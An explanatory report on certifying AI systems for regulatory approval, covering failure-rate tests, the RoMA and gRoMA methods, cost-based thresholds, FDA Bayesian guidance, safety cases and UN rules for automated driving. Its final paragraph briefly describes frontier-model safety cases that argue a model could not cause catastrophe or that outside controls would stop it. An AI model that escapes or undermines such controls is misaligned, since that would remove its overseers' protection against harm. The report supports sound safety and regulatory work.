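The statistical method also matters. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, tried on two AI products, in which testers agree limits with stakeholders and draw a sample with experts' help. They calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping, or redrawing cases from the sample many times. But bootstrapping doesn't work for a failure rate if the test found no failures. Every redrawn sample also has none, so the interval suggests a failure rate of zero, however small the test was.

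Nessler and colleagues, who support the test, say that it can measure how a chatbot responds to typical opening prompts but cannot predict what a user will get by deliberately searching for forbidden output. Its results also can't be relied on for a system that keeps changing its own behaviour after the test.

### A limit set by a public authority

Levy and Perl put more emphasis on who sets the limit. They would have a public authority set both the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, which here means the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or differently worded requests. They compare choosing the failure probability to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept in return for mobility.

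This would take the choice of threshold away from the company that wants to sell the system. The authority would also have to publish its limit before anyone knew which products would pass.

They propose checking systems against the limit with two tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy helped develop. The tools work without access to a model's internal workings, so a company could have its system certified without revealing its design. But they require the confidence score the model gives each possible answer, which some commercial systems don't provide.

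### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate a failure rate

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, wanted to estimate errors too rare to count directly. Their method, with the extension that gRoMA adds, has five steps:

1. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes, for example, 1,000 copies with small random changes.
2. The network classifies each copy, and the tester records the highest confidence score it gives to any wrong label.
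3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, a formula called the Box–Cox transformation rescales them and the tester checks again. If the second check fails, the method gives no result.
4. The tester uses the average and spread of the scores to calculate how much of the bell curve lies above a threshold, such as 60% confidence. This is the estimated probability that a random change causes a confident mistake.
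5. gRoMA repeats this for many images in a category, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

In one example, the wrong-label scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, and this is the estimated chance of a confident mistake.

The method depends on the scores following a normal distribution, or bell curve. Levy and Katz found that the scores were normal for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images before rescaling. With rescaling, the method gave a result in 82% of runs in one experiment and about 90% in another. The check for normality is also lenient. It treats the scores as normal unless there is evidence that they aren't, so unclear evidence counts in the applicant's favour, which it would not do in an approval test.

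For very rare failures, the curve has to extend far beyond the data. A failure probability of one in a billion means the threshold lies six standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 scores is usually only a little over three standard deviations above it, so the tester has no data from the part of the curve that determines the result. If the true standard deviation is just 2% larger than the measured one, the failure probability doubles.

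When the check fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the input domain until the scores become normal and marking the rest as uncertified. The certificate would then cover the conditions that suit the tool, which may not be the most important ones in use.

The evidence for the method's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA with an algorithm that calculates the exact share of failing inputs. On the six small networks for which the exact algorithm finished, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact failure rates. Those rates ranged from about 11% to 95%, far above anything a safety regulator would accept. One network failed on 10.6% of inputs, but RoMA estimated 9.6%, so the network would have wrongly passed a test with a 10% limit.

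Levy and Perl's description of this comparison suggests that it included ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. But the exact algorithm ran out of time on those networks after 24 hours, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA was on them. In another experiment, Levy and colleagues tested two language models on sentences with typing errors. The scores were not normally distributed, yet the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values. This suggests that RoMA can be useful when its assumption of normality fails, although again only for failure rates of around 6%.

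gRoMA leaves out some failures altogether. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tested a network that classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. They measured robustness only around images that it got right, and reported scores of 99.52% to 99.91% for the ten categories. The roughly 6% of images that the network got wrong without any disturbance did not count. A braking system certified in this way could overlook some pedestrians in perfect conditions, and those mistakes would not affect its score.

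The margin of error in that experiment was five percentage points, about ten times the estimated failure rate of the lowest-scoring category. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true one, Levy and colleagues put the chance of a larger error at under 0.16%. The formula requires a range that is certain to contain every score, but Levy and colleagues estimated theirs from the spread of the scores. With the only range known for certain, 0 to 1, and 100 images per category, the formula allows up to a 61% chance that the average overstates the true robustness by five points or more.

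### Certifying one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with a hypothetical test of a car's automatic emergency brake. The authority adopts the limit used in aviation for the most critical functions, one failure in a billion operating hours, and divides this "risk budget" among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the camera. The probability of failure under each disturbance is weighted by how often that disturbance occurs. If glare affects 2% of driving time and the system fails in glare with a probability of one in 100 million, glare uses a fifth of the budget. The developer then runs gRoMA on images of pedestrians, and the system passes if the upper bound is within the limit.

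Levy and Perl call this a proof of concept, but they report no test of an actual braking system. They say that Hoeffding's inequality allows the developer to calculate in advance how many samples it needs to certify a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For a limit $L$ and a false approval rate $\alpha$, even if every sample is perfect, the formula requires

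$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2L^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $L = 10^{-9}$, Hoeffding's formula requires about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ samples. An exact binomial test with no failures requires only about $\ln(1/\alpha)/L$, or 4.6 billion. Hoeffding's formula requires more because it divides by $L^2$ instead of $L$. It holds for any score between 0 and 1 and doesn't account for how rare failures are.

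| Limit on the failure rate | Exact test, no failures | Hoeffding's inequality, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

A computer that checked a million images per second would finish the exact test in 77 minutes, but would need about 73,000 years for the test based on Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to abandon safe models. At this limit, even a developer with a safe model could not collect enough samples to pass.

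Even the exact test would require 4.6 billion independent scenes. A thousand altered copies of one photograph cover a thousand disturbances, but they are not independent scenes because they all show the same pedestrian on the same street. Other industries also face the question of whether any test before sale can rule out such rare failures.

The units don't match either. The limit is per hour of operation, while the test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. Most contain no pedestrian, and a system that misses someone in one picture may find them in the next, so the developer can't simply divide the hourly limit by 108,000, which would give a limit of about one in 100 trillion per picture. To convert one rate into the other, the developer would need to know how often the car meets pedestrians and how many pictures in a row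 the system can miss before it brakes too late. The weights in the risk budget describe only how common each disturbance is.

### What regulators could keep

An authority can set a limit and leave the testing to others, whether or not they use RoMA or Hoeffding's inequality. For example, it could publish a maximum failure rate of 1% for programs that read prescriptions, and any competent laboratory could test a program against that limit by drawing random prescriptions and counting every wrong dose. The laboratory would need only the program's answers, which is even less access to the model than RoMA requires. The risk budget is also useful if all its parts use the same unit.

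The authority should also set the confidence level, which is not one of the two parameters Levy and Perl have it fix. Otherwise a developer could choose 60% confidence instead of 99% and need only a fifth as many failure-free cases to pass.

RoMA could still help developers before the official test. Levy and Katz found that random changes caused confident mistakes in 2.9% of cases for pictures of cats and 0.6% for trucks. Such a difference shows a developer where to look for problems, even if neither figure is accurate enough for a certificate.

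A program can meet the 1% limit and still fail a repeat test, so Levy and Perl's claim that a repeat "either confirms or defeats" a certificate needs qualifying. A prescription reader that fails on 0.5% of uses, for example, would fail a repeat of the 2,000-case test about one time in five. A failed repeat is a reason to investigate, but the regulator would need a lower confidence bound above 1% to show that the program exceeds the limit.

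## The required confidence should depend on the costs of error and on prior evidence

Decision theorists would require different confidence levels for a surgical robot and a spam filter. Philosophers were already debating in the 1950s who should decide how much confidence is enough.

### Why choosing a confidence level is a value judgement

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. Anyone who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual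 significance levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. If the scientist only declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of them may get the wrong advice.

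Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection was weighty and that his view needed a better theory of probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele later defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

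Jeffrey's division of labour suits product approval fairly well. A laboratory can report 12 failures in 2,000 prescriptions without saying whether that is good enough. The regulator must decide whether to approve the product, but it approves it for a stated use, so it can estimate how serious a mistake would be in that use.

### From costs to a limit

Suppose the regulator has considered the test results and everything else it knows about a program, and puts the probability that the program is unacceptable at $q$. If it approves the program, its expected cost is $q$ times the cost of a false approval, $C_A$. If it rejects the program, its expected cost is $(1-q)$ times the cost of a false rejection, $C_R$. Approval is the better choice when $q\,C_A < (1-q)\,C_R$, which gives

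$$q < \frac{C_R}{C_A + C_R}$$

If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the regulator should approve the program when the probability that it is unacceptable is below 1/11, or about 9%. The limit is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 1% if a false approval is 100 times as bad. The regulator only needs to judge how many times worse one error is than the other, so it doesn't have to put a price on a wrong dose.

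The 9% limit applies to $q$, not to the false approval rate. To convert it into a limit on the false approval rate, the regulator needs to know what fraction of the programs submitted for approval are unacceptable.

### Why the other applicants matter

Suppose 1,000 companies apply and 30% of their programs are unacceptable. A test with a 5% false approval rate and 80% power would pass 15 of the 300 unacceptable programs and 560 of the 700 acceptable ones. Only 2.6% of the programs that pass would be unacceptable, well under the 9% limit.

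If 90% of the programs are unacceptable, 45 of the 900 unacceptable ones pass, along with 80 of the 100 acceptable ones, so 36% of the programs that pass are unacceptable. If a false approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the regulator should not approve a program on the strength of this test, even though the test is as strict as before. Passing it justifies approval only when fewer than about 62% of applicants are unacceptable.

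The number of failures gives a regulator more information than a pass alone. The table shows how many failures in 2,000 prescriptions the cost rule would allow if every unacceptable program fails on exactly 1% of uses and every acceptable one on 0.5%. A false approval is again assumed to be ten times as bad as a false rejection.

| Share of applicants that are unacceptable | Most failures allowed | False approval rate | Chance that a good program passes |
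|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 10.4% | 92% |
| 30% | 12 | 3.8% | 79% |
| 50% | 11 | 2.1% | 70% |
| 90% | 7 | 0.07% | 22% |

The conventional test, which allows up to 12 failures, is the best one if 30% of applicants are unacceptable. It would be too strict if that share were lower and too lenient if it were higher. The best limit also depends on the costs of error: with 30% unacceptable, it would be 15 failures if a false approval were as costly as a false rejection, but only 9 if a false approval were 100 times as costly.

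Taken literally, the rule can lead to decisions that few regulators would want to defend. If only 2% of applicants were unacceptable and the test had a 5% false approval rate and 80% power, a program that failed would still have only an 8.8% chance of being unacceptable. Under the rule, the regulator should then approve programs whether they pass or fail, which makes the test pointless.

A regulator that has approved hundreds of similar products can estimate the share from experience. For a new kind of product, it would have to guess. The share can also change if an easy test attracts weaker products.

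### The best error rates for US drug trials

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applied this reasoning to trials for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which a useless drug usually has a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo had set out the method in a 2015 working paper with the same title.

Before the trial, their model gives a drug a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of causing side effects without any benefit. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, the average harm from medical treatment, on a scale where 1 means death. The harm of rejecting a working drug is the severity of the disease on the same scale. They calculated severity from 2010 US data by adding deaths to years lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.

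Patients also lose out during a trial, because some take a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for a good one. The model includes these costs, and a computer finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected total. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for 25 leading causes of death, including these:

| Disease | Severity | Best false approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
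|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% | 2,447 |

The 2019 version gives optimal false positive rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, the deadliest disease on its list, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, the mildest. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. A trial with a 2.5% rate and 90% power would be best for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases on the list.

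The direction of these results is convincing, but the exact rates depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, the harm of rejecting a working drug equals the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured everyone. If a drug for pancreatic cancer removed only a tenth of the disease's burden, the best false approval rate under the model's formulas would be about 3.6% instead of 27.9%.

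The starting probability matters just as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best false approval rate rises to 51.2%, so a useless drug would pass more often than not. In a trial of this kind, a rate above 50% also means that a drug could pass even if its patients did slightly worse than those on the placebo. They present the higher rate as more humane, but it could equally be a reason to limit how much a small change in a guessed probability can alter the approval standard.

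Software regulators could use the same method if they could measure both harms on one scale. They might be right to set a lenient test for a program that reads prescriptions in a clinic with no pharmacist, and a stricter one in a hospital where three people already check each dose.

### Manski's case for replacing hypothesis tests

The economist Charles Manski would abandon hypothesis tests for such decisions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) complains that researchers usually allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 10% to 20% chance of a false negative, though the theory behind the tests justifies neither figure. The tests don't account for how much patients lose from a mistake. They are also suited to choosing between two options, while doctors often have several. Regulators may also have other options, such as approving a program only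 for pharmacies where someone checks every dose.

Manski prefers a rule called minimax regret. For each possible true failure rate, the regulator calculates a test's regret by multiplying the chance of a wrong decision by the harm it would do. The regulator then picks the test with the lowest maximum regret. This rule accounts for the size of mistakes without requiring anyone to guess how common bad products are.

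In the pharmacy example, suppose the staff who enter doses by hand get 1% of them wrong. Approving a program that fails on 1.2% of prescriptions would add 200 wrong doses per 100,000. Rejecting one that fails on 0.7% would leave 300 wrong doses per 100,000 that the program could have prevented. The test that allows up to 12 failures in 2,000 rejects the second program 64% of the time, a regret of about 190 wrong doses per 100,000, which is roughly the highest for that test. If the regulator instead approves every program with a measured failure rate of 1% or less, the highest regret is about 50.

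By this measure, the simple comparison with the limit is much better than the test with a guaranteed false approval rate, because the programs it wrongly approves are mostly just over the limit and do little extra harm. This result depends on counting all wrong doses equally. If a wrong dose caused by a bad approval counts more than about four times as much as one caused by a bad rejection, the stricter test has the lower regret. People who insist on a low false approval rate may have such a ratio in mind, and under Manski's method they would have to state it.

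The approach can also make trials much smaller. *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) reexamines a melanoma trial that assigned 971 patients to lymph node surgery and 968 to observation. The trial's designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference in survival, which is a regret of 0.85 percentage points. According to the paper, 244 patients in each group would have kept regret within that limit, if chronic swelling after surgery lowers a patient's welfare by a fifth.

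That calculation concerns treatments doctors already use. It doesn't cover trials for regulatory approval, where the company's profit can affect which products it submits. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) applies minimax regret to approval, comparing a new treatment with an existing one whose effects are known.

Manski also warns about uncertainty that a larger sample cannot remove. Suppose a program makes 12 known errors on 2,000 prescriptions, but experts can't agree on the right dose for another 40. The failure rate in the sample could be anything from 0.6% to 2.6%. If experts disagree just as often about new cases, testing 20,000 prescriptions would leave the range just as wide. The disputed prescriptions may well be the hardest to read, so assuming that the program does equally well on them could be wrong. The regulator should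 ask for this range as well as a 95% confidence level, which accounts only for sampling error.

Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) show in a review that hypothesis testing is a special case of the general decision theory developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. A regulator can therefore keep a test with fixed error rates and use decision theory to choose those rates.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

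The FDA moved towards this position in January 2026 with draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine earlier knowledge with a study's results. A "prior" expresses that earlier knowledge as probabilities. The agency's definition says the prior captures "pre-study information", as quoted in Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026). This description is more useful than "subjective belief" because others can check information.

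FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the draft, says Bayesian methods can support a trial's main conclusion about whether a drug is safe and effective. Companies may borrow data from earlier trials or from other groups of patients in the same trial. The FDA expects this to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where few patients are available. The agency already knew the approach from trials of medical devices, where it is common.

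The FDA's draft guidance still includes fixed error rates. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, expresses disappointment that the first design method in the draft is "Calibration to Type I Error Rate". Under that method, a company can use a prior but has to set the pass mark so that a useless drug still rarely passes.

In February, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad also announced that the agency would normally require one main trial and confirmatory evidence for a new drug, instead of two main trials. According to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, Congress had not required two since 1997. The trade publication BioPharma Dive reports that many drugs had already reached the market with one. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports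 that former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

After the change, approval depends heavily on the confirmatory evidence. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5% level, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. Suppose 90% of the drugs that reach this stage are useless and each trial has 90% power. Then 20% of the drugs that pass one trial are useless, compared with 0.7% of those that pass two. For a single trial to do as well as two, the confirmatory evidence alone would have to lower the chance that the drug is useless from 90% to 20%. Strong laboratory results or data on a closely related drug might do that.

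### Priors that suit the applicant

Critics worry that companies will choose whatever prior gets their product approved. For example, suppose a regulator starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and wants a 95% probability that a prescription-reading program fails on fewer than 1% of uses. The program must then handle 298 test cases without a failure. If the company persuades the regulator to count 200 failure-free cases from the previous version, the program needs only 98 new ones.

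Borrowing data from the old version saves time and money at little risk if the new version works as well. But if an update has raised the failure rate to 1%, the program has a 37% chance of passing the 98 new cases, compared with about 5% if no data had been borrowed. The regulator could give the old cases half weight, which would require 198 new ones and reduce the chance to 14%. The difficulty with calibrating a Bayesian test to the type I error rate is that it can cancel the benefit of earlier evidence. If the regulator insisted on a false approval rate of 5% regardless of that evidence, the company would need 299 new cases, and the old data would not reduce that number.

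Regulators can limit the abuse. Slides from a drug development course at UCSF say that the company and the FDA should agree on the prior before the trial. If the prior has too much influence, they can discount it, raise the pass mark or enlarge the trial. The slides give the example of Xyntha, which the FDA approved using a prior based on safety data from a previous version of the product.

Another reply is that regulators use earlier knowledge anyway. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) argues that the main advantage of Bayesian methods is that they include this knowledge formally and openly. An official who trusts a company because of its good record may ask for fewer tests without writing down why. If the prior is written down, anyone can change it and see whether the decision changes.

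These answers are persuasive where earlier data exist and someone other than the applicant can check them. They are weaker for an entirely new AI system, which may have no relevant data. Very rare failures need especially cautious priors. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA itself could supply well-informed priors, because it sees confidential results from the whole industry. An AI regulator could do the same once it had collected enough test results, and companies would then have no say in choosing the priors.

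### Whether companies could plan for the limits

Companies would lose the predictability of a fixed test if the regulator chose the costs and the prior only after seeing each application. To avoid most of this problem, the regulator could publish a cost ratio and an assumed share of unacceptable products for each class, such as programs that enter drug doses, and keep them fixed for several years. Companies could then calculate the number of permitted failures as easily as they can with a 5% rule. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that a board of patients, doctors, companies and others advise on the costs, while FDA officials make the decisions. Interest groups would surely argue about the ratio, but they would do so in public and before anyone knew which products it would help.

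Published limits can still be unfair to some applicants. In the example with 2,000 prescriptions, a good program's chance of passing falls from 79% to 22% if the share of bad applicants rises from 30% to 90%, through no fault of its maker. The company would need about 4,500 cases to raise that chance to 80%. It could also offer other evidence that its program is not typical, and a regulator that uses priors should be willing to consider it.

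## Approval should rest on a reasoned safety argument

Advocates of safety cases want regulators to consider test results without letting a single number decide approval. For an AI system that reads prescriptions, a failure rate measures how often it enters the wrong dose. The danger to patients also depends on how wrong the doses are, who checks them and what happens after a software update. In a safety case, the developer must address all of this in one structured argument, with evidence for each step. That evidence can cover failures too rare to appear in a test of any practical size.

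### A safety case for the prescription reader

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use. For the pharmacy program, the claim might be that no more than ten wrong doses per 100,000 prescriptions reach patients, provided a pharmacist checks every dose. The developer divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and admits what could still be wrong.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
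|---|---|---|
| The program enters a wrong dose on at most 1% of prescriptions | 12 failures in 2,000 random prescriptions, an upper confidence bound of 0.97% | Doctors have since started using a new form |
| Pharmacists miss at most 1% of the program's wrong doses | A trial in which pharmacists missed 9 of 300 wrong doses | Pharmacists may check less carefully once they trust the program |
| The company will notice if the program gets worse | A plan to check 500 random prescriptions a month | Pharmacies may be slow to send them |

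The program passes the test from the earlier sections, but that test supports only the first sub-claim. The second sub-claim fails because pharmacists missed 3% of the wrong doses, and at 95% confidence they could be missing up to 5.2%. Multiplying the two upper bounds gives about 50 wrong doses per 100,000 prescriptions, five times the number in the main claim. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the combined figure holds with at least 90% confidence. The developer would have to improve the program or the pharmacists' checking, even though the program meets its own 1% limit.

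The regulator could instead apply a fixed test to the program and the pharmacists together, but that would take nearly 30,000 prescriptions without a single uncaught error. Dividing the claim into parts requires much less evidence, though the developer must then show that the parts combine as the argument assumes. If the 300 wrong doses in the trial were easier to spot than the program's usual mistakes, the argument would overstate the system's safety.

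An assessor can use the stated doubts to decide what to investigate. For example, they might ask for another test on the new form, or repeat the pharmacists' trial without warning six months after launch.

### Reducing risk below a limit

A company that only has to meet a numerical limit can stop improving its product once it meets that limit. British health and safety law goes further and requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal held in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that under this standard an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

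Suppose a pharmacy chain fills a million prescriptions a year and 60 wrong doses reach patients, fewer than the 100 that a limit of ten per 100,000 allows. Showing pharmacists an enlarged image of unclear handwriting would cost £15,000 a year and prevent 30 of these errors, at £500 each. Having another pharmacist check every prescription would then cost £2 million a year and prevent 25 more, at £80,000 each. The numerical limit requires neither precaution, but the duty to reduce risk requires the enlarged image. The chain could argue that the extra check is grossly disproportionate if most wrong doses do little harm.

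The duty becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper, even if the law does not change. It is also less predictable than a limit, because the company and the regulator may disagree about how much avoiding an error is worth.

Regulators can combine numerical risk limits with judgment about each case. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits. It treated a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

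Article 9 of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". That wording doesn't include cost, so on paper the duty is stricter than the British one.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Even the statistical part of a safety case depends on judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four value-laden choices behind any claim that a model is accurate enough. Developers choose what to measure, how to balance several measures, how to take the measurements and what result is good enough.

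Their main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app claims 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program could come close to this figure by calling every mole harmless. If 20 of every 10,000 moles are melanomas, such a program is right 99.8% of the time. Although it would never find a cancer, it would also pass the 2,000-case test with a 1% failure limit more than 99.9% of the time.

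Developers can avoid this problem by measuring recall, the share of melanomas the program finds, and precision, the share of flagged moles that really are melanomas. The F1 score combines the two. Here are two imaginary programs that examine the same 10,000 moles:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Harmless moles flagged, out of 9,980 | 400 | 30 |
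| Accuracy | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| Precision | 4.5% | 32% |
| F1 score | 8.7% | 44% |

Program B does better than program A on every measure except recall, but it misses six cancers, while A misses only one. A is the better choice if a missed melanoma is more than 74 times as bad as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even using such a ratio is a value judgement, because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. They see advantages in reporting each measure separately, because a combined score hides the weight its designers gave to each kind of error.

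Developers also have to set priorities when they choose test cases. They often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in each set of data. If they have many characteristics to balance, they need a very large dataset or have to compromise. A test set could have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but very few Black women, so developers could miss poor performance in that group.

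The acceptance threshold depends on the program's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say the program should do better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-ups of high-risk patients. If it only supplements visits to a family doctor, a lower standard may be enough. Comparing the program with people also raises questions such as whether it has to match the average doctor or the best one.

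They conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" under the AI Act because its high-risk uses are so varied. This is a convincing argument against one threshold for both hiring tools and melanoma detectors, but it doesn't rule out a threshold for a single use. A regulator could decide that software replacing dermatologists' check-ups must find at least 95% of melanomas, set a limit on false alarms and test both at 95% confidence. The regulator would have to make all four choices first and publish its reasons.

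### Checks on documents and checks on behaviour

An assessor also needs to know what kinds of evidence to ask for. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) groups the Act's duties into 11 requirements. Seven of them, including human oversight, robustness and privacy, come from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping.

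They divide each requirement into smaller parts and list ways to check them. A check is either a control, which concerns procedures and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. They also record whether each check applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For example, confirming that a person can take over from the system at any time is a control on processes and the final product.

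The seven listed checks for human oversight are all controls. An assessor could therefore confirm that pharmacists can overrule the prescription reader but never measure how often they notice its mistakes. The trial with 300 wrong doses in the safety case above measures this.

Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests. But the only one under "Accuracy & Uncertainty" checks whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. A program that reports 60% confidence on every prescription and gets 60% of them right would pass, although no pharmacy should use it. Buscemi and colleagues don't intend the list to be exhaustive, and an assessor would need to add a failure rate and a limit on it.

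### Driverless vehicles under UN and UK rules

The most important new regime based on safety cases is for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted global rules for automated driving systems (Gardner 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The rules cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that can ask a person to take over.

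The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it is binding on countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes No. 26 as a non-binding template that each country can choose whether to adopt into law.

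UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. That was too early for the binding version, because the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

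Both versions require a manufacturer to show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and creates no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and submit a safety case supported by simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. After the vehicles go on sale, it must monitor them and report dangerous events.

The draft rules for autonomous vehicles set few numerical thresholds for approval. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative said that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation.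 The regulation requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no test on a sample of journeys could prove that a system meets this requirement.

Manufacturers also have to work out what a competent and careful driver would do. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them choose a method as long as they explain it, without treating any one approach as better. The same car could meet the standard or fall short of it depending on whether, for example, the manufacturer compares its cars' crash rate with that of sober human drivers or simulates how an attentive driver would react in each dangerous situation.

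Some of the evidence could still be statistical. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on warning signs that come before crashes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means a randomly chosen crash would score as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Close following is much more common than crashing, so a manufacturer could measure it with far less driving.

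It is harder to make a safety case for a system in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to steering. Japan has told the UN working group that it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions, which makes accidents difficult to investigate. A manufacturer can't easily argue from the design of a system it doesn't understand, so it has to rely more on tests and monitoring. Nessler and colleagues cite the same difficulty as a reason to make statistical testing compulsory.

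Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a "self-driving test" that is a legal definition rather than a statistical test. A vehicle meets it if it can drive itself to "an acceptably safe standard" and with "an acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic rules. The Act gives no figure for either. The government must issue safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

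Gardner expects the UN rules to shape Britain's technical requirements for approving vehicles. The Act adds its own system for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising vehicles on the road. Much of the detail will come in secondary legislation, so the government could still ask for a stated confidence level.

### Safety arguments for frontier models

Developers also write safety arguments for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can randomly sample all the ways such a model might contribute to a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

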